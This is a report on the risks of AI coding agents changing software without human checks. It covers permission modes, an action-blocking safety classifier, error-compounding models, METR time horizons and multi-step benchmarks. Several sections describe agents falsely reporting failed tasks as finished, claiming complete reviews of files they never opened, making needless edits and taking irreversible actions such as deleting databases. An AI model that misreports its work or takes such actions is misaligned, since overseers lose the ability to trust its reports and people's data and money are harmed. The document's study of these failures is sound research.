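# Risks of letting language-model agents change evolving software without human checks, and how far incremental fixes reduce them

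## How an AI agent changes software that keeps changing

A coding agent is a large language model that runs in a loop. It chooses an action, such as opening a file or running a command, reads the result, and chooses again. The program around the model, called the harness, supplies the text the model reads, carries out its commands, runs the tests and determines when the loop ends. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are widely used examples. Earlier coding assistants suggested the next few lines while a programmer typed, and the programmer kept or discarded them. Agents take on whole tasks. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026), a study of what happens to agent-written code after projects accept it, describes programmers as moving from manual coding towards directing such tasks.

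Most software in use is never finished, because tax rules change, customers ask for new features, and the outside components it relies on get new versions. *A Survey on Large Language Model Impact on Software Evolvability and Maintainability* (Matias, Freire and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes maintainability, the ease with which people can modify, correct or test a system, from evolvability, its capacity to adapt to new requirements over the years. The survey reviewed 87 papers published up to the end of 2024 and found that most research looked at isolated activities, such as generating a piece of code or repairing a bug. That research does not show what happens when agents make change after change to the same system, which matters most when no person checks one change before the next begins.

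### One change, from request to release

A repository stores a program's source code and the history of its versions. A commit is one saved entry in that history. A test is a short program that runs part of the software and compares the result with an expected one. Continuous integration is a service that runs the tests automatically whenever someone proposes a change. Deployment means putting a new version into production, the machines that serve real customers and hold real data.

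Suppose the owner of an online shop asks an agent to "give 10 percent off orders of €100 or more". This request is the specification, the statement of what the change should achieve. The agent searches the repository for the code that computes the bill, reads it, and edits it. It also writes a test that checks that a €200 basket with free shipping comes to €180. The test passes and the agent reports the task as finished. It opens a pull request, a proposal to add its commits to the main version. Continuous integration runs all the tests again, a person or an automatic rule merges the change, and deployment puts it into production. The next request starts from the changed code.

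The owner never mentioned shipping. Suppose the owner meant the price of the goods, but the agent used the total including shipping. A customer with €97 of goods and €5 of shipping now pays €91.80 instead of €102. The test cannot detect this, because its basket qualifies on either reading. Later the owner asks for 15 percent off for members. The agent adds a case for members to the existing rule, which still counts shipping, so the same basket costs a member €86.70. The owner then asks the agent to lower the threshold to €80 and credit every customer who would have qualified that month. The agent writes a script that uses the month's orders to add credits to accounts. An order with €78 of goods and €5 of shipping earns an €8.30 credit that the owner never meant to give, and some customers spend these credits before anyone checks.

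The shop lacked an outside check, which is a verdict on the work from a source other than the agent. A person who tries the checkout can provide one, and so can hidden tests, which are automatic tests of the required behaviour that the agent cannot see or edit. A silent miss is a change that the agent reports as finished but that fails its hidden tests. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), a monograph that treats the agent as one component in a larger system of tests, permissions and review, opens with a similar situation. The tests pass and a reviewer looks at a short list of changed lines, but the record may still not establish whether the tests exercised the behaviour that mattered. Across 1,750 runs on 50 tasks with four models, one model submitted work in every one of its runs, but an outside check accepted only 44 percent of it. Jarmak singles out this model, so the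 figure illustrates how large the gap between finished and correct work can be and is not an average.

### The same cycle with nobody in it

*AI-Driven Self-Evolving Software* (Cai, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a small prototype in which every step runs without a programmer. One agent interprets what the user wants and looks for an existing program that does it. If there is none, a second agent writes one, a third tests it, and an automatic component stores it for later use. The system began with no stored programs. When a user asked for the weather in Beijing, it wrote and stored a forecasting program, which it ran again with a new city when the user asked about London.

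Since an agent's tests may be as wrong as its code, the prototype relies on agreement. The code-writing agent produces N candidate programs, and the system runs all of them on the same set of inputs. For two candidates pᵢ and pⱼ, the mismatch ℓ(pᵢ, pⱼ) is 1 if they behave differently on any input and 0 if they behave alike on all of them. Each candidate's risk is the sum of its mismatches:

risk(pᵢ) = Σⱼ ℓ(pᵢ, pⱼ)

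The system keeps the candidate with the lowest risk and breaks ties by counting crashes. The method is attractive because no one has to supply a correct answer, but that also limits it. In the shop example, if four of five candidates count shipping towards the €100 and one does not, then on any set of inputs that separates the two readings, the four each score 1 and the fifth scores 4. The system discards the only program that does what the owner meant. Checking for agreement filters out accidental slips but not a misreading that most candidates share, and candidates from one model answering one request may well share it. Cai and colleagues describe the method as only a partial answer. Their evidence is four light scenarios, which the student authors judged themselves, so it shows that the full loop can work but very little about how such a system performs after a hundred changes.

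### What changes besides the code

The shop's third request changed data outside the repository. Anyone can restore last month's code from the commit history in minutes, but that does not take back the credits, which are in the production database, or the goods that customers bought with them, which are already in the post. An irreversible action is one whose effects nobody can remove by restoring the code or the agent's own state. Issuing those credits was a mild example, and agents have also deleted production databases.

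The agent changes too. Vendors replace the underlying model, and many harnesses keep notes from earlier sessions or read instruction files stored next to the code. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) reports that among recently created projects with such configuration files, 35 percent had changed them more than twenty times, compared with 15 percent of older projects. So the agent that handles the shop's second request may be configured differently from the one that handled the first, even if the owner has changed nothing.

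Each change therefore leaves something behind for the next in the code, in the live environment and its data, and in the agent's settings and memory. Together, these are called carried-over state. The commit history records the code well, but it records the agent's instructions only if they are kept in the repository, and it does not record the customers' balances.

### Where a person has to approve

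How much autonomy an agent has depends on the point at which its work must wait for a person.

| A person must approve | What happens without a person | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Each line | The assistant only proposes text | The owner's programmer accepts or deletes each suggestion |
| Each action | The agent reads files but waits before edits and commands | The programmer clicks "approve" before the price code changes |
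| Each finished change | The agent edits, runs commands and tests | The programmer reads the pull request before merging it |
| Each release | The agent also merges its changes | Changes pile up all week and the owner releases them on Friday |
| Nothing | The agent also deploys | The new discount is live minutes after the request |

Work in the last two rows is unattended, since the agent can start a new change on top of one that nobody has looked at. It is easy to confuse approving an agent's actions with approving its finished changes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the example of Nuro, a company that lets research agents run overnight without approving their individual actions. Its engineers still receive the finished pull requests for review in the morning.

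Claude Code long asked before every command or file edit. Many users disliked this, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that constant clicking leads to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users could instead run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that is safe but needs new configuration for each new capability, or turn the prompts off altogether. Since August 2026, the default on most individual and team plans has been a classifier that checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the user. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

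*Rethinking Autonomy* (Navneet and Chandra, 2025) instead sorts AI behaviour into suggestive, generative, autonomous and destructive actions, and argues that as autonomy increases, risk rises and human attention falls. The argument is plausible but relies heavily on one well-known incident. The scale also mixes how independently an AI acts with what its actions do, which should be kept separate because a person can approve a destructive action and an agent can take a harmless one alone. For example, the shop's credit script would have lost the same amount of money if a tired programmer had approved it.

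### How much code agents write, and how often nobody approves

Anthropic and Google both report that AI writes most of their new code. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity because it counts lines of code. According to Google's *Cloud Next '26* (2026), 75 percent of the company's new code was generated by AI and approved by engineers as of April 2026, up from 50 percent the previous autumn. Google's figure does not separate code written by agents from simpler code completion.

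Estimates of the share of code written by AI can differ widely. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, endorsed a figure of 90 percent for the company but said it did not hold uniformly across teams. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* later put the company-wide average at the time nearer to 50 percent. Fraga (2026) reported in *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz* that by October 2026 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had dropped the measure as no longer relevant. The company now tracks productivity and quality.

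Academic counts of open-source code are lower and vary more. Robbes and colleagues looked at nearly 12,800 GitHub projects created after August 2025, each with at least 100 commits and 5,000 lines of code, and found traces of coding agents in 72 to 76 percent of them, compared with 26 to 33 percent of older projects. In 41 percent of the new projects for which they had adoption data, agents had helped with more than a fifth of the commits. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) measured activity instead, and found that commits attributable to AI grew from 1.6 percent of non-bot activity in December 2025 to 6.7 percent in March 2026 in the projects it examined. The two results are compatible because a project counts as an adopter after a single trace, while most of its commits may still come from people. Both methods miss agents that leave no trace, so the true shares are probably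 higher.

The best figures on how often users let agents act without approval come from Anthropic and cover its own products. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users, so some of them had replaced approving in advance with watching and stepping in. The median stretch of work lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1 percent grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. When Anthropic changed the default, it reported that by the summer a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off, and that users approved 97 percent of the prompts they did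 see. The share of sessions without action-by-action approval has almost certainly risen since.

In a sample of just under a million actions by agents that customers built on Anthropic's models, 73 percent appeared to have a person involved somewhere and 0.8 percent, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. Claude classified the actions, and Anthropic cautions that it cannot see any review that happens later in a customer's own process.

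None of these figures counts strictly unattended changes. Google's 75 percent is code that engineers approved. Anthropic says that its engineers direct and review what Claude writes, and that an automated reviewer reads each proposed change before it merges. Agents are known to write a great deal of code, but it is much less clear how much of that code is built on before a person has looked at it.

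### Two meanings of "incremental", and the claim in two forms

Programmers call a change incremental when it is small and someone or something checks it before the next one. The shop owner who asks for the discount, tries the checkout, and only then asks for the members' rate is working incrementally, whatever model the agent runs on. AI developers use the word for gradual progress in models and tools. Anthropic says most progress between major breakthroughs is incremental: "we scale something up, see what breaks, fix it, and try again." A shop can switch to a better model and still make large, unchecked changes.

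An incremental fix is any gradual improvement to models, tools or working practice that still leaves agents changing software without human checks. Examples include a stronger model, extra tests, a habit of making smaller changes, and a staged release, in which a change goes to a small share of users first and spreads only if nothing goes wrong. The claim examined here is that such fixes only partly solve the problems of unattended change.

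The weak form of the claim is that, with the models, tests and habits of any given time, an unattended change has some chance of doing serious harm. This is hard to dispute, and it is equally true of changes made by human programmers. The strong form is that incremental improvements will not solve some problems at all. The risk per change would then stay above some fixed level greater than zero, however long the improvements continue, as long as the arrangement itself stays the same.

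A record of steady improvement does not easily settle which form is right. Suppose the risk of serious harm per thousand changes is 1 in the first year and 0.75 in the second. If it keeps falling by a quarter each year, it will reach 0.56 and then 0.42, and eventually approach zero. If it instead closes half the remaining gap to a floor of 0.5 each year, the next values are 0.63 and 0.56. Both patterns fit the first two years, and noise in real measurements could make the next two hard to tell apart. The case for the strong form, that risk levels off above zero, therefore has to rest mainly on a reason to expect some kind of failure to persist.

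Missing information may be one problem that incremental fixes cannot fully solve. No model can tell from the repository whether the shop's owner meant to include shipping if the owner never wrote it down. A better model might guess right more often, or notice the ambiguity and ask. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, though it may not stop at the right moments. But asking only helps if somebody answers, and then the work is no longer fully unattended. Defenders of incremental fixes can call one short question a modest adjustment, while those who hold the strong form of the objection will say it concedes that incremental fixes are not enough. The two sides disagree partly about how much human involvement can return before the arrangement counts as a different one.

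Both forms concern the risk of a single change, but the software's owners are affected by the total risk from all changes. If better models halve the risk per change and agents make eight times as many changes, the expected number of failures quadruples.

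## How the chance of failure grows with the number of steps

The total risk from many changes depends on how the chances at single steps combine. A step can be one action within a task, such as an edit or a command, or one whole change in a series. The simplest model assumes that the agent gets each step right with the same probability p, regardless of what happened before, and that one wrong step spoils the result. The chance of success over N steps is then

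P(success) = p^N

If each step succeeds independently with probability p = 0.99, the agent gets through ten steps 90 percent of the time. Its chance of success falls below one half at 69 steps and reaches 37 percent at 100. If a better model makes a tenth as many errors (p = 0.999), its chance of success falls below one half at 693 steps. The number of steps an agent can take before reaching that point is roughly inversely proportional to its error rate, but for any p below 1, the chance of success still approaches zero as the steps add up.

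The formula leaves out recovery. A coding agent that runs the tests after an edit and sees one fail can often fix the mistake. The formula also leaves out dependence between errors. Suppose an agent gets 99 percent of steps right on average, but all its errors fall in the one run in a hundred where it misread the request at the start. Then 99 percent of its 100-step runs contain no errors, compared with 37 percent if the errors were independent. For the same average error rate, clustering leaves more runs free of errors but puts many more errors in the runs that have any.

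*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents that carry out long tasks, treats independent errors as a useful baseline, not a confirmed law. One of its examples is Vending-Bench, in which agents run a simulated vending-machine business for a very long time. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went off course and rarely recovered. This pattern does not look like the smooth decline in success that independent errors would produce.

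### Errors that enter and errors that get repaired

Recovery is easy to add. Suppose that after each step the work is either clean or contaminated, meaning that it contains an error that later steps will use. At each step, clean work becomes contaminated with probability q, and contaminated work becomes clean again with probability r. If xₙ is the chance that the work is contaminated after n steps, then

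xₙ₊₁ = xₙ(1 − r) + (1 − xₙ)q

The value settles where the flow in both directions is equal, so that (1 − x)q = xr. This gives a long-run contaminated share of

x = q / (q + r)

With an error rate of q = 0.05 per step and a repair rate of r = 0.2, the work is contaminated 20 percent of the time. If better checks raise r to 0.6, the share falls to about 8 percent. Without better checks, the agent would have to cut its error rate from 5 percent per step to 1.7 percent to get the same result. In this model the ratio of contaminated to clean work is q/r, so tripling the repair rate has the same effect as cutting the error rate to a third. With no repair (r = 0), the chance that the work is still clean after n steps is (1 − q)^n, as in the first formula.

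Repair reduces how long errors last but does not prevent them. At q = 0.05, the chance of completing 100 steps without an error is 0.6 percent, whatever r is. An error lasts five steps on average when r = 0.2 and fewer than two when r = 0.6. The shorter duration helps a lot with code, which a programmer can correct later. It helps less with the shop's credits, since the agent can issue them in one contaminated step.

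The repair rate r also depends on the kind of error. The agent's own tests can catch a typing slip within a step or two, but they missed the shop's shipping error, so r was zero for that error until somebody outside the loop looked. If each step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of introducing an error of this kind, the chance that at least one is present after 1,000 steps is 63 percent, however quickly the agent fixes everything else. Direct measurements of r are scarce. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found no response that removed the faulty state in 95 failed runs, but a sample of failed runs excludes those in which a repair prevented failure.

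### Ord's constant hazard rate

Success rates on tasks of different lengths can be used to test these models. The best-known data come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes METR's method. Staff first estimate how long each task takes a human expert, mostly by paying skilled professionals to attempt it. They then run the agent on each task, usually six times, and fit a curve of success against human time. The agent's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50 percent success rate. It measures the difficulty of the work, not how long the agent runs, because agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

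The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation of METR's early results in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). The hazard rate is the chance of failing at the next step, given no failure so far. Ord suggested that each agent has a roughly constant hazard rate for every minute that a person would need for the task. If T₅₀ is the 50 percent horizon, the chance of success on a task of length t is

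S(t) = 2^(−t/T₅₀)

This has the same form as p^N, with minutes in place of steps. T₅₀, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, works like a half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50 percent chance of finishing one day's work has a 25 percent chance of finishing two days' work.

If the chance of failure per minute is constant, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80 percent of the time should be about a third of the length at which it succeeds half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model on METR's tasks, the two lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents recover poorly from earlier mistakes. People did better on long tasks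 than a constant failure rate would predict. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which would imply a 6 percent success rate at twelve hours, but their actual rate there was above 20 percent.

### A hazard rate that falls

Gus Hamilton then fitted METR's data with the Weibull distribution, a standard tool for studying how long things last. It adds one parameter, k:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/T₅₀)^k)

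If k = 1, the hazard is constant and the formula reduces to Ord's. If k is greater than 1, the hazard rises as the task goes on, as it does for a machine part that wears out. If k is less than 1, the hazard falls. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, which persuaded Ord to withdraw his hypothesis in February 2026. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* gives k as about 0.6 for most agents and about 0.37 for people. With k = 0.6, the hazard at ten hours is about 40 percent of the hazard at one hour.

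The difference matters most far from the 50 percent mark. The length at which success is 99 percent follows from setting S(t) = 0.99:

T₉₉ = T₅₀ × (log₂(1/0.99))^(1/k) ≈ T₅₀ × 0.0145^(1/k)

The table applies this to three workers who all have a 50 percent horizon of ten hours.

| | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Typical agent (k = 0.6) | Person (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on a one-hour task | 93% | 84% | 74% |
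| Success on a ten-hour task | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Success on a forty-hour task | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| Longest task with 99% success | 9 minutes | 31 seconds | 0.4 seconds |

Compared with a constant hazard, a falling hazard means fewer failures on very long tasks but more on short ones. On these figures, an agent that succeeds on half of all ten-hour tasks fails more than 1 percent of the time on one-minute changes, so it may not be safe to trust with a ten-minute change.

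The last column shows why nobody should take the short end too literally. People do not fail one time in a hundred at everything that takes longer than half a second. METR's own curve, which fits the data slightly better than the Weibull, has a different shape. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write it as

log(P / (1 − P)) = α − β log₂ t

where P is the chance of success, α reflects the agent's ability and β sets how steeply the odds fall with each doubling of length. Statisticians call this a log-logistic curve. Near the 50 percent mark it is almost indistinguishable from the Weibull, but Ord notes that the Weibull puts the 99 percent horizon at only a twentieth of the log-logistic's. For the ten-hour agent, that would mean about ten minutes instead of 31 seconds. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible in advance,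 and concludes that 99 percent horizons are deeply uncertain. METR does not publish them, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

In Hamilton's analysis, newer models had much lower hazard rates, but k hardly changed. This part of the analysis supports the view that incremental improvement will keep working. If this pattern continues, the task horizon will grow by the same factor at every success rate, so the 99 percent horizon will double as often as the 50 percent one, though it will reach any given length later. At one doubling every four months, agents would go from 50 to 99 percent success at a given task length in about two years if k = 1 and in nearly three and a half if k = 0.6. The curve shows no sign of a minimum failure rate, but METR's tasks are well specified, so they probably wouldn't reveal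 one caused by missing information.

### Studies in which failure speeds up

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) points the opposite way. It ran nine models through 10,664 attempts at artificial tasks whose number of steps could be set exactly. The four kinds of task were keeping account balances, tracking a variable, applying a series of edits to a short string, and following a hidden chain in which each lookup revealed only the next link. A p^N curve fitted best in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, accuracy stayed high up to a certain length and then fell sharply.

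Success rates fell most steeply on the hidden chain. Qwen2.5-72B, an open Chinese model, succeeded every time at two and four steps, 87 percent of the time at eight, and 13 percent at sixteen. If its chance of failure per step had stayed constant, it would have succeeded 76 percent of the time at sixteen steps, so that chance must have risen. However, the scores change in increments of about one-fifteenth, so each is probably based on only about fifteen attempts. The models are also old by the standards of late 2026, and several are small.

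Mittal's more general evidence for a rising hazard is weaker. Average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third, and agents rarely recovered once they had made an error. But average accuracy would also fall if clean runs went wrong at a constant rate and were never repaired, because the share of contaminated runs would grow with every step. The decline therefore fits the two-state model with q constant and r close to zero, which makes it good evidence of poor repair but little evidence about the hazard as defined above.

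The same paper projects a success rate of 42 percent at eight steps and 24 percent at a hundred from an average reliability of 0.61 per step. The formula gives 0.61^8, or 2 percent, at eight steps and practically nothing at a hundred. Averaging separate curves for very reliable and very unreliable combinations could produce numbers like Mittal's, but then 0.61 would not describe any of those combinations. The paper's result on the harness is more useful. When Mittal shortened the history that the agent could see but kept the number of steps the same, success fell faster with length. The number of dependent steps seems to have hurt the agents more than the amount of text did, and cutting the text removed information they needed.

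In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested ten open models on more realistic work, with 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing and 23,392 runs in total. They gave partial credit for completed subtasks. In software, the average score fell from 0.90 on tasks that take a person up to five minutes to 0.44 on tasks that take two hours or more. In document processing, it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. The time a person needs for a task is evidently a poor guide to the number of risky steps, since an agent may need only a few actions to process a document that takes a person hours.

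Khanal and colleagues found that reliability on software tasks falls sharply as the tasks get longer. They argue that reliability falls faster than linearly with task length because errors are positively correlated, meaning that a confused agent tends to stay confused. This explanation is not quite right. At a given average error rate, correlation makes a perfect run more likely, as in the example of the misread request, though it can lower the partial score of a run that has gone wrong. Their time categories also widen from five minutes to more than two hours, so the drops between later categories would be bigger even if the chance of failure per minute were constant.

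They also looked for "meltdowns", in which an agent's choice of tools suddenly becomes disorderly. The most capable models had the highest meltdown rates, up to 19 percent, which the researchers attribute to these models' more ambitious strategies. Adding a memory of earlier steps to the harness did not improve any of the ten models' scores on long tasks.

The reasons for failure also change as tasks get longer. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 variants and Claude models on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They lengthened tasks by adding necessary steps or joining several tasks together. In longer tasks, bad plans and forgotten constraints made up a larger share of the failures, and agents broke down at very different lengths in the four settings. This counts against a fixed per-step probability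 p, because remembering a constraint is harder at step 50 than at step 5. Wang and colleagues infer that larger models alone will not be enough, but their evidence on which failures are most common doesn't establish how fast each kind declines as models improve.

### How both findings can be true

The hazard, which is the chance of failure at a given step for tasks that have not yet failed, can fall in pooled data while it rises in every task. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy, with a 1 percent hazard at the first step, and half are hard, with a 10 percent hazard. The average hazard at the first step is 5.5 percent. If the two hazards climb steadily to 1.5 and 15 percent by step 21, 78 percent of the easy tasks will have survived to that step, but only 7 percent of the hard ones. The average hazard among the surviving tasks will then be 2.6 percent, less than half of what it was at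 the start. The average falls, even though the agent has become more likely to fail at both kinds of task, because most of the hard tasks have already failed and are no longer counted.

Ord mentioned a version of this in 2025 as a possible reason why the curve for people was so shallow. If each person in a group has a constant hazard, but some people's hazards are higher than others', the group's overall hazard falls. There is direct evidence that METR's data mix easy and hard tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had been an independent coin toss, nearly all the tasks would have given mixed results.

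Repeated trials on τ-bench, an older test that simulates customer service, show the same pattern. Khanal and colleagues cite results in which GPT-4o completed 61 percent of retail tasks on a single try. If its attempts were independent, it would have a 2 percent chance of succeeding eight times in a row. The actual figure was 25 percent, because it could do some tasks reliably and others hardly at all.

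A second reason not to read k = 0.6 as a sign that agents become less likely to fail as they work is that METR records whether an agent completed a task, not when it went wrong. The falling hazard comes from comparing short tasks with different, longer ones. Mittal's measurements follow single runs step by step, so the two sets of results measure different quantities.

Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found another irregularity in METR's scale. Among tasks that take humans between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI. A model's horizon can therefore jump from three minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This flat stretch in the middle of the scale makes success fall more slowly with length, which would tend to push a fitted k below 1 regardless of what happens within each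 run. Tasks of the same length also differ considerably in difficulty.

There is therefore good evidence that pooling explains at least part of the decline, but nobody has shown how much of the decline remains after accounting for it. Pooling also changes what an owner should do, because repeated attempts, like Cai and colleagues' comparison of candidate programs, filter out random failures but do not help with requests on which the agent always fails. The owner needs a way to recognise those requests.

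### The latest time horizons

METR's time horizons grew from about an hour in early 2025 to half a day in early 2026. In March 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR gave figures of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months later. The second estimate had a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR had few very long tasks, often had to guess how long they take people, and was running out of tasks that the best models could not do. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

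METR published a further update in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially. The same article gives the time-horizon plot a doubling time of four months before the update, compared with the seven months METR found in early 2025. Progress was weaker where success depends on judgement. For example, METR's staff did not find any of the evaluations designed by AI models useful.

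The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, accounted for uncertainty in the human completion times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the errors in the human times were as large as the differences between individual people. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR's averages leave out, raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent.

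METR's tasks differ from work on software that keeps changing, so a horizon of twelve hours does not mean that an agent can look after a live shop for twelve hours. The tasks are self-contained, have clear criteria for success and start from a fresh environment. An automatic scorer outside the agent's control decides the result, so a mistake counts as a failure even if the agent does not report it. METR also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring.

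### Many small changes in a row

An unattended agent usually works through a series of separate requests. METR would count 1,000 one-hour problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as one long task. The falling hazard does not make later requests in such a series safer, because each new request may be a hard one.

The agent with a ten-hour horizon and k = 0.6 has a 55 percent chance of completing a single eight-hour task. If the owner gives it eight unrelated one-hour changes instead, it has an 84 percent chance of getting each one right, but only a 25 percent chance of getting all eight right. With a constant hazard, the chance of completing the long task and the chance of getting all eight changes right would both be 57 percent. Dividing work into smaller pieces helps when something checks each piece before the next begins, which means a higher r in the two-state model, but the division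 alone does not make the work safer.

Suppose a much better agent with a horizon of 100 hours makes 160 one-hour changes in a month. If k is still 0.6, it has a 96 percent chance of getting each change right and about a one in a thousand chance of getting all 160 right. If success instead follows a log-logistic curve, with the odds halving each time the task doubles in length, those chances are 99 percent and about one in five. Existing measurements cannot distinguish the two curves for short tasks, which include most routine software changes.

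## What happens when new work builds on an unnoticed mistake

If an unattended agent makes a mistake and nobody notices, it builds the next change on top of that mistake, as it did when it added the members' discount to a rule that already counted shipping. The formulas above give the chance of at least one such mistake in a series of changes. They don't show how often agents notice their mistakes, or whether an unnoticed mistake makes later requests more likely to fail.

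### Wrong work that agents report as finished

In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) gave four models 50 bug reports from open-source Python projects, five times each. GPT-5, the model with the 44 percent acceptance rate in Jarmak's example, submitted a wrong fix on all five attempts for 19 of the 50 bugs. For almost every bug, each model got either all five attempts right or none, which suggests that it settled on one reading of the report and repeated it. Cai and colleagues' check for agreement would not catch such mistakes. Telling GPT-5 to write and run a failing test before it edited anything did not change its 44 percent success rate.

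Mehta also applied the correct fix before the agents started, so there was nothing left to do. All four models still edited the code in 60 to 90 percent of runs. These models are now old, but later studies have found related problems in newer ones.

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, counted how often failed runs ended with the agent telling the customer that the job was done. On τ²-bench, this happened in 45 percent of failed airline runs and 47 percent of failed retail runs, but only 3 percent of failed telecom runs, where the simulated customer could check the result. Advani suggests that independent checking may discourage false reports, but the telecom tasks also differ in other ways, and they are the only tasks in the data where the customer could check.

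Other models were poor at spotting these false reports. The best of five judge models would rank a false success as more suspicious than a real one about 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The judges tended to accept confident closing messages as true. A simple classifier that counted words and word pairs reached 83 percent on new tasks, though it had to be trained on examples with known outcomes.

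Agents can also misreport the work they did, not just its result. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve recent models to review collections of files, each collection small enough for a model to read at once, and checked the logs to see which files each agent opened. Agents left at least one file unopened in 68 percent of runs, even though seeing a single line counted as opening a file. In 80 percent of those runs, the final report misled the user, usually by claiming a complete review and otherwise by not mentioning the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58 percent of the planted defects, compared with 32 percent for agents that opened every file.

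Requiring agents to delegate parts of the review to subagents working under them increased the number of files read. It did not make reports on incomplete reviews more honest, and neither did using more capable models from the same company. Smyth and colleagues made the collections large and scattered the evidence because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so their rates probably overstate how often it occurs on everyday tasks.

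### Twenty requests on the same code

These studies stop at the end of a task, but in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) let the agent continue past that point. Their benchmark, BOBA-Bench, contains 280 chains of 20 consecutive requests, taken from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects.

To build a chain, Cuadron and Gupta looked for changes in which a project's developers had edited code and tests together. They kept a change only if the new tests failed before it and passed after it. A language model, usually a version of Claude Opus, then wrote a request from the new tests without seeing the developers' code. Models from three companies all had to rate the request as giving an engineer enough information to pass the tests. The developers' own code also had to pass every hidden test at every stage of the chain.

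The agent receives one request at a time, works on the project without internet access, and submits when it judges the work finished. A separate grader runs the hidden tests for that request and all earlier ones, but doesn't show the agent the results. Each request starts a new conversation, in which the agent can see the code and commit history left by its earlier work but not the earlier requests. The chain always continues to request 20.

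Cuadron and Gupta ran each of ten models eight times on every chain and scored the results in two ways:

- **pass@1** is the chance that a single attempt ends with the project passing every hidden test in the chain. An agent can make a mistake at request 5, repair it at request 9, and still complete the chain.
- **Strict pass@1** also requires every request to pass its tests when the agent submits it, with no regression at any point.

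| Model | pass@1 | Strict pass@1 | Attempts with a regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7% | 55.8% | 22.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61.6% | 50.5% | 28.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.2% | 38.7% | 35.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 51.5% | 38.2% | 40.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.2% | 39.8% | 30.1% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 51.1% | 40.9% | 30.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50.3% | 37.6% | 37.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.2% | 33.3% | 42.2% |
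| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 33.7% | 42.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.2% | 27.5% | 42.4% |

On average the models completed 51 percent of chains, and 39 percent by the strict measure. Taken singly, on code that had passed all its tests so far, they completed about 95 percent of requests. The p^N formula gives

0.95^20 ≈ 0.36

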